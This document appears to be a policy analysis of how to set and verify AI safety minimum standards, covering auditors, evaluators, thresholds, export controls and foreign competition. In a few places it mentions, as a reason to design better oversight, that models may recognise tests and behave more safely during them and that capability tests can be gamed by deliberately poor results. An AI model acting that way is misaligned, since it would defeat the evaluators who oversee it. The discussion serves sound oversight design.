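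A threshold based on research spending would miss a small company that matched the leaders through a clever discovery. A company near the threshold might move research to a partner so that the spending appeared in the partner's accounts. If safety research counts towards the total, a developer could become subject to the law by doing more of it, so the definition should exclude that spending.

| Line based on | Main thing it misses | Distortion near the line |
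|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient models, and those that improve with more time to answer | Counting less of the work as training |
| Revenue | Well-funded developers with few sales | Holding back growth |
| Measured capability | Dangers that tests don't find | Weak testing or deliberately poor results |
| Company's AI spending | Small developers that catch up cheaply | Moving research to partners |

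The whole-company threshold seems the best of the four for levelling competition, because companies compete with one another and can shift work between models. It needs a second threshold based on capability, so that the standard also covers a small developer with a frontier model. The second threshold will be hard to administer, but regulators would need it for only a few cases.

### When developers pass the work to their customers

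Many businesses adapt another developer's frontier model for a purpose such as medical screening. A law may cover these specialists, the original developer, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum standard that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer moves first and brings the product's safety to a level $x$, at a cost of $x^2$. The specialist then raises it to $y$, at a cost of $(y-x)^2$. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is $y$. If the two firms split it evenly, their profits are

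$$\tfrac{1}{2}y - x^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}y - (y-x)^2.$$

Without a law, each firm adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety costs the firm as much as it brings in. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose that the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than its current level of safety. The developer can now do nothing, because the law will make the specialist do all the work. The specialist spends 0.240 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245, a tiny profit but better than giving up the business. The developer collects the other 0.245 at no cost, which is more than it earned before, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

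| Minimum required | None | 0.49 for specialist | 0.5 for developer | 0.5 for developer, 1 for specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the revenue split once they know about the 0.49 minimum. The developer then does half the safety work but takes about 88 percent of the revenue. The specialist makes no profit, and the final safety is again 0.49.

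The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but other minimums reduce safety more. With an even split, any minimum on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop its safety work, and one just above 0.375 would cut the product's final safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum of 0.5 or higher can't make the product less safe than it was.

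With suitable minimum standards for both firms, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work, which makes their shared product more valuable, but without a legal requirement neither can trust the other to do more than its own interest requires. This gives a company another reason to ask for regulation, even if it has no competitors to restrain.

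Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly 50,000 simulated games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. Weak minimums aimed mainly at the specialist could still backfire, and minimums of 0.5 and 1 produced the highest combined profit.

The third case in the table resembles the American state laws, which apply to developers but not to the businesses that adapt their models. In this case, safety improves, the developer pays for it, and the specialist gains. In practice, the developer would probably recover some of its cost by charging the specialist more.

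The model has only one developer, which faces no risk that the specialist will leave. A hospital software company choosing among several frontier models could avoid one whose developer had left all the safety work to customers, if it knew this had happened. A legislator who regulates medical or legal uses of AI should still find out how safe existing products are before setting a minimum standard. If nobody knows, it would be prudent to apply a standard to the developer too.

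## Choosing safety requirements that a regulator can verify

A minimum standard equalizes only the safety work that someone can check. An inspector can count tests and look up a release date, but it is much harder to find out whether researchers searched carefully for unforeseen flaws, or whether an executive would have delayed a profitable model if the results had been bad. Raising the fine doesn't help, because a penalty deters only breaches that a regulator has some chance of detecting. Competition will then push developers to skimp on the safety work that nobody can check.

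### When visible work displaces unseen work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job and can't measure another. Its best-known example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the exam. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test.

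A law that requires only the safety work a regulator can see can make AI models less safe. Suppose company A divides 10 units of safety effort between tests, which the regulator can see, and research, which it can't. The model's safety is the two amounts multiplied together, because tests find little without research into what to look for, and research achieves little if nobody tests the result. An even split is best and gives $5 \times 5 = 25$. Now a law requires 8 units of tests. If A's total effort stays the same, only 2 units remain for research, and safety falls by more than a third, to $8 \times 2 = 16$, even though A obeys the law.

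Company B was spending one unit on testing and one on research. The law requires it to do far more testing, and if it still spends one unit on research, its model becomes much safer.

| | No law | 5 units of tests required | 8 units of tests required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Company B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 8 × 1 = 8 |

When the law requires 8 units, A spends 10 units in total and B spends 9. Their costs are nearly equal, but A's model is still twice as safe. If the least careful developer is the main danger, B's gain may be worth A's loss. A requirement of 5 units would have helped B without hurting A. A legislator should therefore find out how much testing the most careful developers already do, because requiring more than that starts to displace their research.

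A's model ends up safer than before if the law makes A raise its safety budget above 11.125 units, because with 8 units of tests, A needs $25/8 = 3.125$ units of research to bring safety back to 25. The model also ends up safer if the tests make research much easier, for instance by showing researchers where the model fails. If the effects of tests and research were added instead of multiplied, moving effort from one to the other would not change the model's safety.

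Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general rule for how strongly to reward visible work. Write $B_1$ for the benefit of one more unit of it, $B_2$ for the benefit of one more unit of unseen work, and $d$ for the amount of unseen work that each extra visible unit displaces. If the employer can measure the visible work exactly, the best reward per unit is

$$B_1 - dB_2.$$

At A's even split, another unit of testing or research is worth 5 and each test displaces one unit of research, so the best reward is $5 - 5 = 0$. If tests help research, $d$ is negative and the best reward is more than the tests are worth by themselves. A legal requirement works much like a reward, because a developer that meets it avoids a fine.

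They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom penalize lateness, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure care or good advice, and a builder racing a deadline would give less of both. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so their contracts often include deadlines.

The argument against rewarding work that a regulator can observe assumes that people will do some of the unobserved work without a reward. A developer under heavy competition may already have cut its unobserved research to almost nothing, in which case a testing rule would displace little of it.

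*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* also suggests two ways to protect work that can't be measured. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For AI, outsiders could run the required tests so that a developer's own researchers don't lose time to them, though the developer would still have to pay. The employer can also make competing activities less rewarding. A regulator can make every company wait before releasing a model, even though it can't measure a company's willingness to delay. Researchers who can't release early have less reason to stop looking for flaws, and a release date is easy to check.

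### What a law can require

A developer can meet any of the usual requirements without making its model safer, so a regulator has to know how a developer could evade each one.

| Requirement | What somebody checks | Who can check it | How to comply without added safety | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending or computing power for safety | Accounts and computing logs | Financial auditors with technical help | Relabel ordinary product work as safety | Reported spending jumps while staff and projects stay the same |
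| Named procedures, such as six months of testing | Dates, records and staffing | Inspectors or independent assessors | Test carelessly, or test an early version | Tests never delay or change a release |
| Test results | Scores on set tests | Government testers or independent assessors | Train the model for the test | Scores get much worse on new, secret questions |
| Safety case | An argument that the model is safe enough, with evidence | Expert reviewers | Leave out inconvenient evidence | The argument hardly changes from one model to the next |
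| Incident reports | Reports, compared with the company's logs | The regulator | Look less hard, or call serious events minor | Outsiders discover incidents first |
| Access for outside evaluators | Staff, records and unreleased models | Evaluators who report to the regulator | Keep evaluators away from real decisions | The company refuses requests or answers them late |

A spending share equalizes cost more directly than any other requirement in the table, and the amount required grows with the size of the company. But it is the least closely tied to safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. If that work counts as safety spending, a company may meet the requirement without doing anything new.

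*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body under government supervision, like the one that governs American stockbrokers. Its rules could include a minimum testing period and a minimum share of revenue for safety. Thomas prefers rules about procedure to rules about outcomes because they are easier to verify. If a rule specified outcomes, whoever supervised the auditors would have to run its own tests to check their results. That difficulty is real, but procedures are easy to verify partly because compliance shows so little about the quality of the safety work. For example, a company could meet a six-month testing minimum by assigning two uninterested employees to the task.

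Test results come closer to what the public cares about, but models can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, for example because something in the task suggests that it is a test. A good score may therefore come from a safe model or from one that recognizes tests. People also disagree about who should write the tests. OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of the blueprint, accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Otherwise the companies would largely decide what counts as dangerous.

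A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants have long relied on safety cases. The developer has to defend a conclusion and can cite research that no fixed list of tests would have counted, so a safety case shows regulators some safety work they would otherwise miss. Reviewers need enough expertise to notice what is missing, and they need the whole document. Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint a developer would write its own safety report and then decide what to redact, and suggests that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

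Safety cases require every developer to demonstrate the same level of safety, which will cost more for a company with a more dangerous model because it has more to prove. This difference in cost is sensible as long as reviewers hold every company to the same standard.

A duty to report incidents requires a definition of "incident", and lawmakers tend to underestimate how hard it is to write one. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later nobody had settled which incidents count. Reporting also makes careful companies look bad, since a company that watches its models closely will find more to report. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty. In September 2026, Lehane proposed requiring developers to watch for models that violate human intent or established boundaries, and to show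 that their safeguards work. An inspector could check the monitoring fairly well by staging a violation and seeing whether the company catches it. Neither duty would cover most uses of an open-weight model, because its publisher can't monitor them.

Combining these requirements is useful because a tactic that gets past one check may not get past another. A company that relabels product work as safety work will struggle to build a convincing safety case from it, and an evaluator inside the company can find out whether a test ever changed a decision.

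### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Most of these checks rely on an outsider to report honestly on a company that may be paying for the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on how much the payment matters, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

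Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the results to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants that disclosed their audit fees paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

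All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent technicians from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning.
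- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Towards the end, technicians also visited some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the technicians' readings were above it. A suspicious 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell in the narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the technicians'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

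That figure fell by about 80 percent under the new system, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so an influx of better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those values shrinks the average reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

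The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Plants cut their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. By the same logic, an honest audit of an AI developer would probably achieve little if the largest possible fine were $1 million.

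Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the technicians might have started colluding with the auditors if the system had lasted longer.

### Choosing and paying AI assessors

Lawmakers could easily recreate Gujarat's old audit system in AI, with qualified and certified auditors whom the developers choose and pay. Khan sees this problem in OpenAI's blueprint and suggests rotating the auditors or having someone other than the developer select them. Gujarat's audit reports were unreliable even though the old system limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, so the evidence favours independent selection. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor can still hope to win next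 year's contract by being lenient.

A regulator could copy the Gujarat package fairly closely. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would set the fee and choose the assessor at random, and another team would repeat some of the tests. Thomas dislikes two layers of technical review because they duplicate work, but the Gujarat package, which removed most of the false reports, included repeating a fifth of the readings.

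Paying AI assessors for accuracy would be harder because two assessors of a model can agree and both be wrong, whereas a second visit to a chimney can measure its pollution level. A bonus for matching the second team's findings might only encourage everyone to use the same conventional methods. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this by giving an assessor a model with a planted flaw. This would reveal lazy or dishonest assessors, but it wouldn't show whether a diligent one can find the kinds of flaws that nobody yet knows how to plant.

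There are also far fewer AI assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Khan writes that a pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI does not meaningfully exist. Assigning assessors at random achieves less if there are only three firms to choose from, particularly if all three do other work for the same developers. Each assessor would also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A single long term that the developer can't renew would suit AI well.

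Unannounced tests matter as much as independent assessors. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI model that recognizes a test may similarly be able to behave more safely during it, even without its developer's help. Assessors should therefore run some of their tests through ordinary customer accounts, on the version the public uses.

### California's assessor laws

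On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about who may assess AI. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as a voluntary framework that starts on January 1. Under it, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help the state identify safety standards. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

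Neither law levels competition by itself. In April, when the pending bill still included liability benefits for participating companies, Thomas objected that a voluntary scheme can't stop competitors from underinvesting in safety. OpenAI supported both bills, but Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require assessments, with common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. California's laws may still be useful preparation, since mandatory assessments would need assessors.

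The usefulness of an audit depends largely on what the assessors measure. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 covered both a check that an AI system complied with state law and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Under SB 53, a legal compliance check would mostly confirm that a developer followed the plan it wrote. An assessment against a shared standard could show that one developer's safeguards were weaker than another's.

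The independence rules may also address the wrong conflict of interest. An earlier text of AB 1405, summarized in LegiList's *AB 1405*, restricted audits of companies that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. That addresses loyalty to a past employer, but in Gujarat the temptation came largely from the prospect of the next contract, and a voluntary scheme presumably leaves each developer free to choose its next auditor.

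Even a registry of auditors can cost millions of dollars a year. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the responsible agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the version of the bill then under discussion. That would have covered enrolling auditors and taking complaints about them, but not testing models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would examine the unseen work more directly. An evaluator working on site could learn that a company had abandoned a line of safety research, or that an executive had overruled a worrying test result. In the earlier example, the evaluator could see that company A had cut its research spending from 5 units to 2.

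The promises are voluntary, and a company that chooses its own evaluators can choose agreeable ones. Evaluators who work closely with a company may also become more lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own experiment, however, auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months with the same colleagues.

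A law could require every frontier developer to accept evaluators whom the regulator chooses and pays. The evaluators should serve fixed terms and report to the regulator without needing the company's permission. Many of them will have worked at an AI company, because few other people have the skills. Khan considers this nearly unavoidable for government testers too. He wants rules on conflicts of interest, including a waiting period between jobs. Evaluators would also see trade secrets, so the same person shouldn't move directly from one developer to its rival.

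Evaluators also need the same access at every company. If one company lets them read everything and another shows them only finished reports, the more open company will appear to have more problems. Until a law sets the level of access, each company could make its promises easier to check by publishing who its evaluators are, who pays them, and which of their requests for access it refused.

### How much a government tester can do

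Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might not need a market of private assessors. Khan argues that officials could run the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than private assessors could. Officials would also have classified knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack.

Verification is limited by the regulator's capacity. OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release without penalty. The requirement would therefore weaken when CAISI had too much work. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, or $20 million for each of five developers. Computing power for tests is comparatively cheap, but Khan expects shortages of expert staff, who can earn more at the companies,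 and of secure facilities for classified work.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year and one team needs six weeks to evaluate a model. The 20 evaluations take 120 team-weeks, so three teams are enough if the releases are evenly spaced. But if all five developers want to launch in the same six weeks, and a missed deadline means automatic permission, two models are released without an evaluation. A company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could choose a busy month. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead. That closes the loophole, but the last developer in the queue would have to wait and could lose customers to a rival that happened to apply a week earlier.

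The regulator could reduce the queue by requiring notice when training begins and by hiring enough staff for the busiest weeks instead of the average week. Thomas proposes paying these staff with fees from developers, so that they could earn market salaries and wouldn't depend on Congress for annual funding. The stockbrokers' regulator raises its $1.3 billion budget from its industry this way. A fee for each evaluation, like the one Roosevelt wanted for each slaughtered animal, would let the number of testers grow with the number of models.

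## Dealing with developers outside the jurisdiction

A national law can't bind a developer outside its jurisdiction, however many inspectors enforce it. Suppose the law makes Bores's companies A and B test for six months, while a third company, C, trains its models in another country and tests for one month. A and B now compete on equal terms with each other, but both are at a disadvantage to C. C launches five months earlier, wins customers wherever it is free to sell, and spends the revenue on chips and researchers for its next model. The law then governs a shrinking part of the industry. If the first developer to build a very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, the law could be worse than having no law, because it would have helped the least careful company get there first. A catastrophe caused by C would also hurt the people the law was meant to protect as badly as one caused by A.

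This is the best objection to a national safety minimum. How much of it is true depends on where C sells, how far behind it starts, and what kind of delay the law imposes.

### Who is out of reach

Foreign developers are easiest to regulate when they sell into the territory. Regulators usually set a market-access condition, a rule that applies to anyone who sells there, wherever they made the product. The EU's AI Act works this way. It generally requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. A regulator can keep a company out of the market even if the company has no local assets to seize.

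Conditions on sales don't bind a foreign developer that sells nothing in the jurisdiction. That developer can still compete for customers in other countries and for the lead in AI development. An open-weight publisher may be almost as hard to regulate, even if its model is popular in the jurisdiction, because users can download the model from anywhere. A government could forbid domestic cloud companies to host it, but users would keep running private copies.

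If the law depends on where training happens, a domestic developer can avoid it by training abroad. A market-access condition prevents this for models sold at home, but it doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research, because there is no sale. A legislator can close that gap by applying the standards to any company headquartered in the jurisdiction, covering whatever the company and its affiliates do anywhere. The developer would then have to move the whole company to avoid the standards.

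| Remedy | Foreign developer that sells here | Foreign developer that doesn't | Domestic developer training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | Reached | Not reached | Reached for models it sells here |
| Duty tied to headquarters | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Conditions on chips and cloud computing | Reached if it needs them | Reached if it needs them | Reached |
| Mutual recognition of standards | Reached if its own country has an equal standard | Same | Depends on the host country |
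| International agreement with verification | Reached if its country joins | Same | Reached if either country joins and enforces it |

### How quickly a lead disappears

A one-time delay shortens a lead by a fixed amount, while a slower pace keeps shortening it. Suppose domestic developers are four months ahead of their foreign rivals. A single three-month delay leaves them one month ahead, and they keep that lead if both sides then move at the same speed. A rule that slows their progress by 10 percent barely reduces the lead at first, but they lose a tenth of a month every month, so the lead is gone after 40 months.

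Write $L_0$ for the starting lead in months, $D$ for the one-off delay, $s$ for the fraction by which the rule slows domestic developers, and $r$ for the fraction by which anything else, such as a shortage of chips, slows their rivals. After $t$ months the lead is

$$L(t) = L_0 - D - (s - r)\,t.$$

If a chip shortage slows the rivals by 10 percent too, the last term vanishes and the lead never shrinks.

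Delays can also recur. Suppose a developer has a four-month lead and every new model must wait three months before release. If the developer can't start on the next model until the wait is over, its lead shrinks to one month after the first wait, and the rival is two months ahead after the second. If it can train the next model during the wait, each release comes three months late but the developer keeps its research lead.

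The example assumes that the rival makes its own progress. A rival that mostly copies released models four months after they appear will stay about four months behind however fast the leader moves, so slowing the leader also slows the rival. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any developer's progress comes from copying.

#### What the measurements show

The research group Epoch AI has measured how long other models take to match the leading model on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

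| Starting lead | After a three-month delay | Time for a 10% slowdown to use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (open-weight average) | None | 30 months |
| 4 months (smallest Chinese gap) | 1 month | 40 months |
| 7 months (average Chinese gap) | 4 months | 70 months |

Both estimates are about a year old and compare models on benchmarks, which some developers train for more than others. They also can't include unreleased models.

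The reach of an American safety minimum depends on both the developer's country and whether the model's weights are open. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish open weights too, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. The minimum can bind an American publisher of open weights and can block a closed Chinese service, but it can do little about a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

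Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites another widely quoted figure, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. The figure comes from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which compared the two countries' top models on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It measures users' preferences in chat as of early 2025, so it can't be converted into months of lead or a measure of dangerous capabilities.

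### Whether developers leave

Leakage is the movement of an activity, or of its market share, to places where a rule doesn't apply. The best measurements of it come from studies of environmental law, most of which find some leakage but not a large amount.

- Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the Clean Air Act Amendments led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent.
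- Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked at countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The carbon emitted in making their imports from countries without targets rose by about 8 percent.
- Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved emissions abroad.

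A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

Economists also simulate leakage. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 such studies of climate policy and found average leakage of 14 percent, so for every 100 tonnes that the regulated countries cut, emissions elsewhere rose by 14. With a charge on carbon-intensive imports, the average fell to 6 percent.

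These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Leakage was low partly because European governments gave many exposed factories free permits, which reduced the burden of the rule. A cement works is also hard to move, while a developer can rent computing power in another country within weeks, though its researchers and investors are less mobile. The biggest difference is that AI developers compete to be first. If 14 percent of a polluting activity moves abroad, the law keeps 86 percent of its benefit. But if AI is a winner-takes-all race and a safety law slows careful developers just enough that they lose the lead, the law might lose most of its benefit even though hardly any business moves.

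Technology companies do sometimes keep products out of strict markets:

- Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU until July.
- Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU that December.
- In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its AI features in the EU, and iPhone users there got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans.
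- In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

So companies' threats to withhold products are credible, but three of these four delays lasted only two to five months. The companies were mostly concerned about data protection and competition rules, so the cases are weak evidence of how they would respond to a safety minimum. Withholding a product also doesn't disadvantage careful companies inside the strict market, because customers there lose a choice and the companies that comply gain the business.

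### Market access and the pull of a large market

A company will accept a market's terms if it earns more there than the terms cost. Suppose the earlier developer with $40 billion in revenue keeps half of it as profit and loses $300 million for each month it delays a model worldwide. If a strict market brings in a fifth of its revenue, leaving would cost it $4 billion a year in profit. A six-month worldwide delay would cost $1.8 billion, so the developer would accept the delay. If the market brings in only 2 percent of revenue, leaving would cost $400 million a year, and the developer would leave.

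But the developer can more cheaply launch on time everywhere else and six months late in the strict market. With a fifth of its revenue there, the delay costs roughly $360 million. A waiting period that applies only to local sales will therefore tend to produce staggered launches rather than a worldwide slowdown.

A law can apply to models sold in the country or to developers based there. If it applies to sales, domestic company A and foreign company C face the same rule in every market, so A is at no disadvantage. But both can release an untested model abroad, and a dangerous model can do harm across borders. If the law applies to developers based in the country, A has to test before releasing anywhere, and C can reach customers in other countries first. The EU's AI Act applies to sales. A large country that is home to most of the leading developers would get more protection from a law that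 covered both, though those developers would lose some business abroad.

#### When companies adopt one country's rule everywhere

Sometimes a company follows one market's strict rule worldwide because that costs less than making two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that it requires five things: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a willingness to make them strict, a regulated target that can't easily move away (such as consumers rather than capital), and a product that the company can't cheaply split into versions for different markets.

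Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. Developers don't want to train an expensive model twice, so a rule about training data or security during training will probably affect the model they release everywhere. But they can easily vary filters, labels and release dates by country. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would change products sold outside the EU, particularly those of large American companies selling systems the EU considers high-risk. The paper predates the final Act and its duties for general-purpose models. With its multimodal models, Meta instead treated the EU separately from other markets.

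The political scientist David Vogel described a related process, the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress had let California set stricter car-emission standards than the rest of the country, and other states later adopted them. Carmakers that already met a strict standard in one market had less reason to resist it elsewhere, and some gained if their competitors had to meet it too. German manufacturers that built cleaner cars for export to America supported tighter standards in Europe. Similarly, an AI developer that has paid to comply with a safety minimum in one place may support the same rule in another, but not if it could comply with the first rule by filing a document.

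### Chips and cloud computing

Conditions on computing power can apply to a developer that sells nothing in the jurisdiction, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and most of those depend on American technology. The United States already restricted sales of such chips to China when, in November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a rule on computing power that companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

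A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres are counted together, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, 750 would take more than four years to perform the $10^{26}$ operations at which the American state laws start to apply, so the limit is far below what frontier training needs.

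The rule addresses several ways of evading it. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it also applies to customers that train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. Those reports could help a regulator notice an American developer moving its training abroad. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

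The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

This rule may slow Chinese developers, which raises $r$ in the formula above and gives American developers more time for safety work. But it does nothing to make Chinese models safer, and it offers careful Chinese companies no better terms than careless ones. A government that wanted to equalize safety costs would instead supply chips or rented computing power to any developer that accepted the same tests as domestic ones. No such offer exists, and security officials would object that a well-tested model can still serve a rival's military.

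This leverage will also shrink as China makes its own chips. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is building up its own industry (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), though he was defending his own government's policy. If he is right, chip conditions will work for some years yet.

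### Recognizing another country's checks

If two countries each require safety tests, a developer may have to do the same work twice. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests or inspections. The United States and the EU do this for drug factories. By 2019 the American regulator had assessed the inspection systems of all 28 EU members and agreed to rely on their inspections.

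Mutual recognition of AI safety certificates would reduce the cost of complying with a minimum standard without weakening it. It would also give a country with weak rules a reason to strengthen them, since its developers would then need only one set of tests. It works only if the countries' standards are equally strict. If one country recognized certificates issued under another's laxer standard, developers would all get their certificates in the laxer country.

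Recognition can fail, as it did in aviation. Foreign regulators had largely relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator insisted on its own review of the design before it let the aircraft fly again. AI evaluation is much less mature than aircraft certification, so for now it would be safer for countries to recognize each other's records and test results but decide for themselves whether to allow a release.

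### China's own rules

China also regulates its AI developers. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test the model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The risks listed in the standard include discrimination and privacy violations, but also political content that conflicts with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

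Chinese developers spend time and money complying with China's AI rules, so their safety costs aren't zero. But much of that effort goes into controlling a model's public output, which does little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control. The 2023 rules also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They do apply to foreign companies that offer services there, and officials can order non-compliant foreign services to be blocked. China's official AI safety framework, updated in 2025, covers loss of control, but it is guidance and has no penalties.

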